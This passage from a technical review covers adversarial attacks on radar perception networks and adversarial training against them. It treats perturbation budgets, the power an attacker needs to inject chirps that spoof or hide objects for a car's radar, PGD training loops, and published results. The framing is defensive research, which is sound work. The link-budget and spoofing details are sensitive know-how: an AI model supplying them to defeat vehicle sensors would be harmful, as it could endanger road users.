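{ F(s + a) − F(s), for every signal a that the attacker can deliver }

Here s is the raw received signal and F is the whole processing chain. This physically realisable set contains only a small part of the perturbations that an L∞ limit allows.

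Guesmi and Alouani found that ordinary attacks put energy at frequencies where no radar echo would lie, so a filter could remove it. They therefore limited the frequency range of their noise as well as its size. They also made the noise shorter so that it would be harder to detect.

Timing also matters, because in an FMCW radar with bandwidth B, a delay of 1/B moves a peak by one range cell. For a 1 GHz sweep, that delay is one nanosecond. Xing and colleagues' attack allows for timing errors with random shifts of up to 2% of the length of each signal segment. In the imaging study, the injected chirp must have the same start frequency and slope as the radar's own, and a delay that puts it in the intended range cell. The attacker then controls only the chirp's strength and phase, two numbers for each sensor position, whereas a digital attacker could set all 256 samples recorded there.

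Neighbouring cells also depend on each other. Czerkawski and colleagues compute their spectrograms from windows of 64 samples that advance by 16 samples, so each raw sample influences four successive columns. They derive 128 frequency values from each window, so half of the values in a column determine the other half. PGD ignores these dependencies and can produce a spectrogram that matches no possible signal. To check how much of an attack a real signal could produce, a defender can convert the perturbed spectrogram to the nearest waveform, process it again and test the network on the result. This requires the phase, so it does not work directly on spectrograms that hold only power.

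The perturbation must leave the true label intact, because adversarial training keeps the original label. Suppose the only visible difference between "drinking" and "sitting still" is an arm movement 6 dB above the background. A budget of 6 dB can erase that trace or create it, so the network may be trained on the same spectrogram with two different labels. A simple test is to compare recordings with different labels. If two of them differ by no more than 2ε in every cell, where ε is the budget, some spectrogram lies within ε of both, and no network can classify it correctly in both cases. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the budget preserves labels, because random noise alone can make two recordings of the same activity differ by more than 2ε in some cell. Limits based on the activity itself are more informative. For example, when Zhou and colleagues stretch recordings of walking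 in time, they keep the result within ordinary walking speeds of 1.0 to 1.6 metres per second.

### Point clouds

A point cloud has no fixed number of values, so one ε cannot describe every attack on it. An attacker may move, add or remove points, and each action needs its own limit. Most published budgets come from lidar. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a toolkit for testing lidar networks, treats the three actions separately and limits how far each point may move. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead limits the L2 norm of the perturbation over the whole cloud. With a limit of one metre, an attacker could move one point by a metre or 100 points by 10 centimetres each. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) sets hard limits on both the number of added points and the size of the perturbation.

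Perturbation limits designed for lidar need adjusting for radar. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) found that PGD with a 10-centimetre limit reduced the PointPillar detector's mAP from 67.22% to 4.89%. Radar measures distance finely but direction coarsely, and at 50 metres an error of one degree moves a point sideways by 87 centimetres. Radar should therefore have separate limits for range, angle, radial speed and strength, each based on the sensor's measurement error.

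Limits on the number of points should apply to each object separately. Removing three points hardly affects a lidar target with 300 points, but it can leave a pedestrian in a radar cloud with only one or two. Visual inspection is a poor substitute for these limits. According to *adversarial attack on automotive radar point cloud classifiers*, which tested a radar-specific attack on recorded measurements, an indistinguishable perturbation can dramatically reduce classification performance.

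*MadRadar* (2023) used transmitted signals to add false detections, remove genuine ones and move others, and traced the effects through the range-Doppler map, CFAR detection and the clustering of points into objects. The physical budget is again expressed as a power, and the detection threshold determines how many points change.

### Deriving a budget from a transmitter

A defender against injected signals can start from the attacker's equipment and calculate the perturbation it can produce at the network's input. The figures below assume that a 77 GHz radar and an attacker each transmit 10 milliwatts through an antenna with a gain of 10. The radar's receiving antenna has the same gain, and the attacker stands 30 metres from the radar, next to a person with a radar cross-section (effective reflecting area) of 1 square metre.

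1. **Calculate the injected power at the receiver.** In free space it is

   P(inj) = P(a) · G(a) · G(r) · λ² / (4πR)²

   where P(a) and G(a) are the attacker's power and antenna gain, G(r) is the gain of the receiving antenna and R is the distance. The result is about −70 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt).

2. **Calculate the power of the echo.** The radar's signal travels out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance:

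   P(echo) = P(t) · G(t) · G(r) · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴)

   where P(t) and G(t) belong to the radar's transmitter and σ is the cross-section. This gives about −110 dBm. The injected signal is 40 dB stronger, although the two transmitters are identical.

3. **Work out how much of the injected power reaches each cell.** A chirp that matches the radar's own receives the same processing gain as the echo and keeps its advantage of 40 dB. Random noise spread over 1 GHz does much worse. If the receiver passes 10 MHz at any moment, only 1% of the noise enters. With receiver noise of −92 dBm, the noise floor rises by about 4 dB, while the person's cell, which stands 27 dB above the original floor, hardly changes.

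4. **Convert the change to the network's scale.** On a scale of 60 dB, the matching chirp corresponds to an ε of about 0.68 in the cell it hits. The noise corresponds to about 0.07 in cells at the noise floor and practically zero in strong cells. A budget that varies from cell to cell describes this better than a single ε. The defender can obtain one by adding simulated attack signals to raw recordings, processing them and measuring how far each cell moves.

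5. **Compare the result with the true label.** If the calculated budget is large enough to erase or imitate the features that distinguish two classes, the defender should reduce it for training and rely on other means, such as detecting interference, against stronger attackers.

The last step will often determine ε. In this example, a perfectly synchronised attacker would need less than one microwatt to match the person's echo and raise that cell by 6 dB. The result is similar for the radar of Guesmi and Alouani, which transmits about 25 dBm through an antenna with a gain of 7 dB. If an obstacle with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre were 8 metres away, an attacker at the same distance would match its echo with about 2 milliwatts, including antenna gain. Limits on the attacker's power therefore rarely justify a small ε. The justification has to come from other limits, above all the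 attacker's inability to match the radar's chirps in frequency, timing and phase.

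## Adversarial training of micro-Doppler classifiers

Adversarial training differs from ordinary training in that the training program attacks the current network before each weight update, using an attack and a budget the defender has already chosen. Czerkawski and colleagues ran the fullest radar test of the method, on two networks that recognise human activities. Adversarial training raised the networks' accuracy under PGD from zero to between 20% and 40%. With cadence-velocity diagrams (CVDs) as input, accuracy reached about 80%, but the attacks on the two kinds of input may not have been equally strong.

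### The training loop

1. The program draws a batch of clean spectrograms with their labels, usually a few dozen.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD separately on each spectrogram, starting from the clean values or from a random point within the budget.
3. It adds the perturbed spectrograms to the clean ones, or replaces the clean ones with them. The labels stay the same.
4. It computes the average loss and updates the weights once. It then discards the perturbed copies, because the new weights call for new perturbations.
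5. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it tests the network on separate validation data and saves the weights if they are the best so far. The saved weights are called a checkpoint.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can affect robustness. Czerkawski and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. Zhou and colleagues also monitored validation loss and stopped after five epochs without improvement. If the validation spectrograms are clean, this rule selects the best epoch for clean data, which may not be the most robust one. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, trained networks that recognise activities and people from Wi-Fi signals, and stopped according to accuracy on attacked validation data. That is a better way to select for robustness, but it requires attacking the validation set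 after every epoch.

### Steps, mixing and batch normalisation

A cell can move at most the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.10, so a cell could move up to 0.20, enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. With five such steps, no cell could move more than 0.05, and the network would in effect train against half the stated budget. Larger steps reach the edge sooner but search more coarsely. With a step of 0.10, a cell that starts at its clean value can only end up there or at one of the two edges.

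FGSM takes a single step of that size. Training on FGSM examples proved too weak against PGD, and *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning* reports that it was also too weak against BIM and a version of FGSM that starts from a random point.

The mixing ratio ρ sets how much the perturbed spectrogram x′ counts in the loss:

(1 − ρ) · L(θ, x, y) + ρ · L(θ, x′, y)

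The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues corresponds to ρ = 1. Zhou and colleagues add adversarial examples to the original data at each epoch, so ρ = ½ if there is one for every recording. A higher ρ usually improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, because the network can no longer rely on faint patterns that help only on unaltered data.

TRADES, a variant that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested, balances the two aims differently:

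L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two such sets differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second penalises any change of answer within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes set β to 2. The search for δ has to start from a random point because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean input.

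Batch normalisation complicates training on a mix of clean and perturbed spectrograms. Many networks, including the standard form of ResNet-18, have batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs by the mean and spread of the current batch during training and use running averages afterwards. Perturbed spectrograms can have different statistics inside the network, so averages collected from mixed batches may fit neither clean nor perturbed inputs exactly. Leaving these layers in training mode while PGD runs is a programming mistake that can make this worse, because all the intermediate versions of each spectrogram enter the running averages. Each perturbation then also depends on the other recordings in the batch. Using the fixed averages during the attack and returning to training mode for the update avoids both problems. Neither Czerkawski and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured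 the effect of batch normalisation or of the mixing ratio.

### The cost of 20 steps

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per spectrogram in each epoch. Each PGD step adds another pair, so with 20 steps, training on perturbed spectrograms alone takes 21 pairs, or 22 with the clean copies included. For the 876 recordings in Czerkawski and colleagues' training set, 50 epochs take 43,800 pairs without the attack and 919,800 with perturbed spectrograms alone.

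Computing time can increase less than 21-fold, since PGD needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights. If the forward pass, the gradient for the layers' inputs and the gradient for the weights each take one unit of time, an ordinary update takes three units and a PGD step takes two. Twenty PGD steps and one update then take 43 units, about 14 times as long as an ordinary update alone.

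Restarting the attack multiplies the number of passes. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran their 20 steps from each of five random starting points, which takes 101 pairs of passes per example. Attacking the validation data adds further passes. For 438 validation recordings, 20 steps without restarts take 8,760 pairs per epoch, nearly half as many as the training itself. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished network has the same size and speed as one trained in the ordinary way.

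### Two networks and six activities

Czerkawski and colleagues used 1,752 recordings from a public data set in which people walk, sit down, stand up, pick up an object, drink or fall. The FMCW radar worked at 5.8 GHz, a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, so the results are not millimetre-wave evidence. Half of the recordings were used for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. Each set had the same proportions of activities, but the same person could appear in more than one set, so the clean accuracies may be too high for people the model was not trained on. Yang and Yang found that accuracy dropped markedly when they separated their training and test recordings more strictly.

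Each input was a spectrogram of 128 by 128 complex cells, or 32,768 real values. Model A and the smaller Model B are both convolutional networks with 9 by 9 filters. Czerkawski and colleagues trained each model in four ways: normally, on PGD examples, on spectrograms shifted in time, and on both. They then tested each network on clean data, under PGD with 20 steps and a limit of ±0.1, and under the most harmful of a range of time shifts.

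| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Standard | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| | Time shifts | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| | Both | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Model B | Standard | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| | Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| | Time shifts | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | Both | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

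After adversarial training, Model A's robust accuracy was 0.20, only slightly above chance. The six activities are about equally frequent, so a network that always predicted "walking" would score about 0.17 under any attack. Adversarial training also lowered Model A's clean accuracy by seven points and made it less robust to time shifts. Adding time shifts to the adversarial training reversed most of these losses. Clean accuracy rose to 0.90, above that of standard training, and robust accuracy rose to 0.32.

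Time shifts did not help Model B. Alone, they lowered its clean accuracy from 0.89 to 0.78, and combined with PGD examples they left it slightly less robust than adversarial training alone did. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that the network is too small to learn everything at once. This is plausible, but limited capacity does not explain why Model B, the smaller network, gained twice as much as Model A from adversarial training alone.

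The test set has only 438 recordings, so sampling error alone can move these robust accuracies by four or five points. Model A's improvement from 0.20 to 0.32 is larger than that, but Model B's decline from 0.40 to 0.35 could be chance. Each figure also comes from a single trained network and might change with another training run.

### Strong noise, no protection

Czerkawski and colleagues trained all eight networks with Gaussian noise added to the input at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, where the noise is as powerful as the signal. Despite this training on heavily corrupted spectrograms, PGD made the two standard networks misclassify every test recording.

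The size of the noise relative to the attack depends on how the input was scaled, which is not stated. If the typical (root-mean-square) value of a spectrogram was 1, the noise had ten times the amplitude of the largest change PGD could make. If it was 0.1, the two were about equal. In either case, the result fits the earlier comparison of random and worst-case perturbations. Czerkawski and colleagues used the noise to limit overfitting and trained every network with it, so their results do not show whether it helped the adversarially trained networks.

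### Shifts in time and speed

For the time-shift test, Czerkawski and colleagues stretched each spectrogram to 148 columns and kept 128 consecutive columns, starting up to 20 columns late. They said each column covered 4 milliseconds, or 8 for some longer recordings, so the largest shift would be 80 or 160 milliseconds. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the recordings in this data set as 10 seconds long. At that length, each of the 148 columns would cover about 68 milliseconds, and the largest shift would be about 1.4 seconds. The shifts may therefore have been less subtle than Czerkawski and colleagues suggest.

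Even so, a change of starting time should rarely change which activity a recording shows. With standard training, Model A misclassified a recording of someone standing up as "drinking" after a small shift. For a recording of someone picking up an object, it predicted "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 columns. The regular spacing may mean that the network had learned to associate certain features with fixed positions in the image.

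Time shifts affected the classification of walking and falling most. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that the networks recognise these activities by when the movement begins. Such a network could miss a person who is already walking when the recording starts. Training on shifted spectrograms addresses this problem directly. PGD training with a budget of ±0.1 may not cover it, because a shift of even one column can change spectrogram values by more than 0.1.

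Shifts along the speed axis did more harm than shifts in time, and none of the four training schemes included them. When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted the recording of someone picking up an object away from zero speed, both networks classified it as walking with high confidence. They had apparently learned to associate walking more with overall speed than with the pattern of limb movement. Whether that is an error depends on the application, because overall speed is a useful clue in most rooms but fails for someone on a treadmill. A designer who adds such shifts to the training data is deciding that the network should ignore overall speed.

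### Attacks from the other network

Czerkawski and colleagues also tested each network on the PGD examples made for the other. The table's columns show how the surrogate, the network the examples were made for, was trained.

| Network under attack | Standard surrogate | Adversarial | Time shifts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, standard | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Model A, adversarial | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
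| Model A, time shifts | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Model A, both | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Model B, standard | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Model B, adversarial | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Model B, time shifts | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Model B, both | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

An attacker without access to the weights could therefore bring the standard networks down to about 0.40, or 0.25 with a surrogate trained on time shifts. Czerkawski and colleagues say this supports the view that adversarial examples exploit faint patterns in the training data, which different networks learn independently. The surrogate and the target were trained on the same recordings, so an attacker who has to collect other data would probably do less well.

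Adversarial training helped much more against these transferred examples than against direct attacks. Model A with both kinds of training kept an accuracy of 0.86 against examples from the standard Model B, four points below its clean accuracy. Examples from the adversarially trained Model B reduced it to 0.69, so a defender who tests only with a standard surrogate would miss this further drop.

For every network in the table, direct PGD was more effective than any transferred examples. The transfer results therefore provide no evidence that PGD missed stronger perturbations, although more steps or restarts might still lower the figures.

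### Training on cadence-velocity diagrams

Czerkawski and colleagues make a cadence velocity diagram (CVD) by applying a Fourier transform along the time axis of the complex spectrogram and keeping only the magnitudes. Each row shows how often a given speed recurs, for example with each swing of an arm. Delaying a repeating pattern changes the phases of the transform but not its magnitudes, so the diagram depends little on when the recording begins.

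| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Lowest with transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Standard | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Time shifts | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| | Both | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Model B | Standard | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | Time shifts | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| | Both | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

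The CVD networks kept part of their accuracy under PGD even without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 0.80 or 0.81 and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. Accuracy at the worst time shift was between 0.83 and 0.86 for all eight networks, and training on time shifts made little difference. The resistance to time shifts follows from the mathematics of the transform and does not depend on the choice of ε.

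The direct PGD attack on the adversarially trained Model B seems to have been weak, because the model scored 0.80 under it but 0.78 on examples transferred from the standard Model A. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, PGD must have missed some successful perturbations, and Model B's worst-case accuracy is at most 0.78.

A larger doubt concerns the meaning of ±0.1. Czerkawski and colleagues do not specify whether PGD altered the spectrogram before the transform or the finished diagram. If it altered the spectrogram, the two sets of results are directly comparable. If it altered the diagram, everything depends on how the software scales the Fourier transform. For 128 time steps, a change of 0.1 in every cell of the diagram corresponds to the following typical change in the spectrogram:

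| Scaling of the transform | Typical change per spectrogram cell |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.009 |
| Sum divided by √128 | 0.1 |
| Sum divided by 128 | 1.1 |

Common numerical software uses the plain sum by default. Without further rescaling, the attack on the diagrams would then have been about 11 times (21 dB) weaker in amplitude than the attack on the spectrograms, which might account for much of the apparent robustness. If the sum was instead divided by 128, the CVD networks withstood a much stronger attack, and the result is more impressive than it looks.

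A fair comparison would fix the attacker's perturbation in the complex spectrogram, or better in the raw signal, and include the transform in the gradient calculation. Until someone does this, the 0.80 figure is a reason to try CVDs but not proof that they are four times as robust as spectrograms for Model A, or twice as robust for Model B. Outside adversarial tests, Zhou and colleagues found that CVD input made a network more sensitive to many ordinary distortions.

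### Evidence from millimetre waves and Wi-Fi

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with millimetre-wave spectrograms. The change of band matters because the same limb speed produces a Doppler shift 13 times larger at 77 GHz than at 5.8 GHz. In the closest work, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples made from their 77 GHz swimming data. Clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.2%. They tested the network on ordinary distortions but not under PGD, so the gain in robustness to attack at 77 GHz is unknown, and the loss of clean accuracy is known for only one task.

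Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested adversarial training more thoroughly on Wi-Fi data. They used two activity data sets and one of 14 people's gaits, and allowed perturbations with a hundredth of the signal's energy. Czerkawski and colleagues' limit of ±0.1 would permit the same ratio if a typical value in their spectrograms was 1. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections of each class. After adversarial training, the larger networks averaged 84% to 91% under attack and about 98% on clean data. The small networks, with fewer than 100,000 weights, averaged 60% to 76% under attack. On one data set, their clean score was only 75%, compared with about 94% after ordinary training.

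These results support the idea that a network needs spare capacity for adversarial training, which Czerkawski and colleagues' two models left unclear. TRADES raised the small networks' clean score on that data set to 86% and made them slightly more robust. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes recommend it as the better balance, but in their own results for the larger networks, plain adversarial training had higher clean scores than TRADES on all three data sets and higher robust scores on two.

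In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) classify three types of air target from range profiles, which show echo strength along the length of the target, rather than from micro-Doppler data. Their defence combines a fast form of adversarial training with a network that removes noise from the input and a detector for anomalous results. They report an attack success rate of 9.2% and a loss of 2.1 points of clean accuracy, but how much adversarial training contributed to these results is unknown. Such combinations also need to be tested with an attack that takes every stage into account. According to *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning*, an earlier defence, defensive distillation, only hid the network's gradient, and the CW attack got past it by computing the gradient one layer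 earlier.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also suggest smoothing the perturbations used in adversarial training, but they did not try it. They tested smoothing only in attacks on networks without adversarial training. They smoothed each perturbation over time, frequency and antennas after every PGD step, to imitate how a real radio channel spreads energy, and the attack's success rate fell to 5% or less. The low rate may partly reflect a poor search, because smoothing can undo much of what each gradient step achieves. An attack that calculates its gradient through the smoothing would be a fairer test and a better source of training examples.

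## Training range-Doppler detectors and point-cloud networks

An activity classifier returns one label for a whole recording. A car's radar detector must also locate objects, so it returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The training loop is the same for a detector, but the defender must choose which of several errors the attack should cause. No published study appears to have trained a radar detector on adversarial examples and then attacked it within the same perturbation budget. Guesmi and Alouani trained a network on PGD examples made from radar echoes, but it classifies objects without locating them. The rest of the evidence comes from attacks on undefended radar networks, one radar defence of a different kind, and experiments with cameras, lidar and 3D shapes.

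### Loss terms, failures and scores

A detector evaluates many candidate boxes spread over its input. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, a study of camera detectors, divide the usual training loss into three terms:

L = L(cls) + L(loc) + L(obj)

The objectness term, L(obj), covers every candidate box and penalises misjudging whether the box contains an object. The classification term, L(cls), and the localisation term, L(loc), cover only the candidates that match a real object. Localisation often uses the smooth L1 loss, which for an error z is 0.5z² when |z| is below 1 and |z| − 0.5 otherwise. On a range-Doppler map, the centre of a box gives an object's distance and radial speed, so a displaced box makes the car misjudge one or both.

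| Aim of the attack | What it does to the loss | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Raises L(obj) at the object's candidates | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Invent an object | Raises L(obj) at an empty candidate | The car brakes for nothing |
| Move an object | Raises L(loc) | The car brakes too late |
| Change its class | Raises L(cls) | The car expects a cyclist to move like a lorry |

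To score a detector, a tester matches its boxes to the true ones. A common rule requires the correct class and an overlap of at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Unmatched true objects are misses, and unmatched detections are false alarms. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve traced by varying this threshold, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes.

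AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If an attack cuts every score to a third, AP stays the same, but a car that ignores detections below 0.5 no longer reacts to anything. Evaluations should therefore report misses and false alarms at the car's actual threshold alongside mAP. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, partly correct for this in their lidar tests. They count an attack as successful if it pushes the confidence of a correct detection below 0.15, and they exclude objects the detector already missed on clean data.

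A single mAP score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Winter and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used camera detector with a clean mAP of 75.8%, and two of their attacks reduced its mAP to below 20%. EBAD, which aims to cause wrong labels, cut the classification score from 85.8% to 42.0%, but the localisation score only from 79.6% to 64.1%. OSFD, which aims to cause any error, cut the localisation score to 5.2%.

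### PGD on a range-Doppler map

PGD needs few changes to work on a range-Doppler detector:

1. Match the candidates to the true boxes, as in training.
2. Run the map through the network and take its raw outputs. The later step that deletes duplicate boxes, non-maximum suppression, keeps or drops whole boxes and gives no useful gradient for that choice.
3. Run the usual PGD steps on the loss terms for the chosen failure.
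4. Apply non-maximum suppression to the final outputs and check whether the failure has occurred.

To hide an object, the attack raises the sum of −log ô over the candidate boxes that match it, where ô is the predicted probability that a box contains an object. *AdROD* (2026) describes attacks that hide objects from cameras using the same main term, plus a term that keeps the printed patch realistic. To invent an object at a chosen distance and speed, the attack lowers −log ô for the candidate at that position.

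An attack that simply raises the total loss can bias training towards one kind of failure. Suppose a map of 256 by 128 cells has one candidate for every 4 by 4 block, 2,048 in all, and three of them contain objects. Hiding all three by lowering ô from 0.95 to 0.05 adds about 8.8 to the objectness loss. Inventing ten objects by raising ô from 0.01 to 0.90 at empty candidates adds about 22.9. If the ten false objects are no harder to produce, PGD will favour them, and the network will train on few examples of hidden objects. A defender can avoid this by targeting a different failure in each batch.

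When PGD is used to invent objects, its budget should be too small to build a peak that looks exactly like the echo of a car. Otherwise, training with the label "no object" teaches the detector to ignore real cars. An attacker can also transmit ghosts this convincing, and defending against them requires other methods, such as comparison with earlier frames or other sensors.

### Results from camera detectors

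Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on photographs altered by different attacks. The table gives mAP in per cent. The EBAD attack could change each colour value by up to 50 on a scale of 255.

| Training images | Clean test | Under OSFD | Under EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

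Training on one attack left a gap against the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely closed it and lowered clean mAP by less than three points. Mixing clean images in with the attacked ones worked poorly. For a detector trained on a third attack, CAA, reducing the attacked share from 100% to 25% cut mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0% and raised clean mAP by only about two points.

These figures probably overstate the robustness, because the test images were probably made against the original detector, not the retrained one. The detector trained on EBAD scored 70.0% on images from a weaker version of EBAD and 68.7% on clean images, but an attack aimed at its current weights should not improve its score. Winter and colleagues also prepared their training images in advance instead of regenerating them during training. For radar, the useful lesson is that mixing attacks with different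 aims helps, though the size of the gain remains to be measured.

### Moving, adding and removing points

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) extended adversarial attacks from images to point clouds. It attacked PointNet by shifting existing points or adding new ones, and reported a 100% success rate within an acceptable perturbation budget. PointNet processes each point separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. The order of the points therefore does not affect the output, but a few points determine it, and a single added point can replace a maximum.

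Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, sort the attacks on such networks into three types:

- **Shifting** turns the cloud X into X + Δ, where Δ holds a small displacement for each point.
- **Adding** turns it into X ∪ (Z + Δ). The new points Z start at positions that survive PointNet's maximum, and the attack then adjusts them.
- **Removing** scores each point by its contribution to the answer and deletes the highest-scoring ones.

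Point coordinates are continuous, so gradient steps can shift existing points and adjust added ones. *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025) describes an attack on a lidar detector that divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking the sign of each value. The most influential points therefore move furthest, and a clipping step brings them back within the budget. The attack produced false detections, displaced boxes and missed objects.

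Each point is either removed or kept, so the sparseness of radar helps the defender by limiting the number of possible attacks. If an object has eight points and the attacker may remove up to two, there are only 36 possibilities, compared with 45,150 for a lidar object with 300 points. A training program can try all 36 and find the exact worst case, which PGD does not guarantee.

Radar points also carry radial speed and signal strength, which a digital attack can alter without moving the points. On a real object, position, speed and strength are related. The points on a car driving straight ahead have radial speeds of v · cos θ, where v is the car's speed and θ is the angle between its path and the line of sight. Received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a point moved from 20 to 40 metres should become 12 dB weaker. If the training attack ignores these relations, the network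 may learn to detect impossible combinations instead of resisting the displacement, and an attack that follows these relations would then fool it.

Radar points come from an object's few strongest reflectors, whereas lidar points trace its surfaces. Radar points can also jump from frame to frame and may include ghosts from signals that bounced off a wall. *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments*, a University of Waterloo thesis, presents two detectors for radar point clouds. It uses "adversarial" to refer to dust, metal surfaces and similar conditions. The first detector used filtering, clustering and fixed rules, and could not detect pedestrians who stood completely still. An attacker who can set a person's measured speed to zero may not need to fool a network to defeat such a system. The second detector adapted a lidar-style network, and fine-tuning on indoor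 recordings substantially improved how well it detected pedestrians.

### Why the detection threshold blocks gradients

An attack on the points does not show which change to the raw signal would produce the altered points. Finding that change by running PGD on the raw signal requires a gradient through the whole processing chain, which is difficult because of the CFAR threshold. A cell with power P becomes a point if P exceeds the threshold T. Even when P is close to T, a small enough change in the signal does not affect whether the point exists, so the gradient of that decision is zero. Range and speed come from the cell's position in the map, so they also change in jumps unless the software interpolates between cells. Only quantities such as the strength and angle of existing points vary smoothly.

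PGD may therefore fail to remove an object even when a small change would be enough. A defender could mistake this failure for robustness, and training on the failed attacks would teach the network little.

One solution is to replace the hard decision with a smooth weight when computing the gradient:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − T)/τ))

The network multiplies each point's features by its weight w, and τ sets how gradual the transition is. For a cell with P = 12 and T = 10, a τ of 1 gives a weight of 0.88 and a slope of about 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the weight is almost 1, as with the real threshold, but the slope falls to about 0.00000002 and the gradient is useless again. The defender has to choose a τ large enough for the search and then check the attacks it finds with the real threshold. The smooth version also lets PGD find attacks that hide an object by adding energy beside it.

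Lidar networks have a similar difficulty. Many first sort the points into a grid, a step that Chandorkar and colleagues describe as non-differentiable. One of the attacks in *LiDAR-SHIELD* avoids gradients by altering the point cloud with a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, two trial-and-error methods that need only the detector's output. The same approach could attack a radar pipeline with its threshold included, but it takes many runs per example, so it suits testing better than training.

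### Attacks on radar point clouds

Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, attacked R-PointNet, a version of PointNet that uses radar-specific features. It classifies targets from point clouds collected over a few frames. Their attack, R-C&W, is a radar-specific form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which for point clouds generally minimises

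f(X′) + λ · D(X, X′)

Here f is small when the network gives the wrong answer, D measures the distance between the original and altered clouds, and λ sets their relative weight. Hadad and colleagues call for defences because of the large loss of performance on recorded measurements.

This is direct evidence that automotive radar classifiers are vulnerable to digital attacks. It does not show that attacks can hide or invent objects, because R-PointNet labels targets and does not search a scene for them. Combining frames could also limit a real attacker. If a cloud contains five frames and the attacker can disturb only one, about four fifths of the points remain genuine. A digital attack that edits the combined cloud can alter points from all five frames unless the tester restricts it.

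The closest test on detectors is by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They altered the radar point clouds in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, left the camera images unchanged, and ran two detectors that combine radar and camera data. The table gives mAP at the strongest setting of each alteration.

| Change to the radar points | RADIANT | CRN |
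|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Depth error of 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| 50% extra points | 0.372 | 0.537 |

Losing 70% of the radar points lowered mAP by less than 3%, while the strongest vertical blur of the camera images lowered it by about a quarter. Adding 10% false radar points raised mAP slightly for both detectors, so differences of less than 0.01 mean little.

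The small losses are due more to the camera than to robust radar processing. Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain that such detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that fit them. A false point in an empty part of the scene therefore has little effect. This protection would weaken in fog or darkness, when the car depends most on its radar. The researchers did not optimise the changes against either network, so a deliberate attack that moved the most influential points could do more harm. They also did not train either detector to resist the changes.

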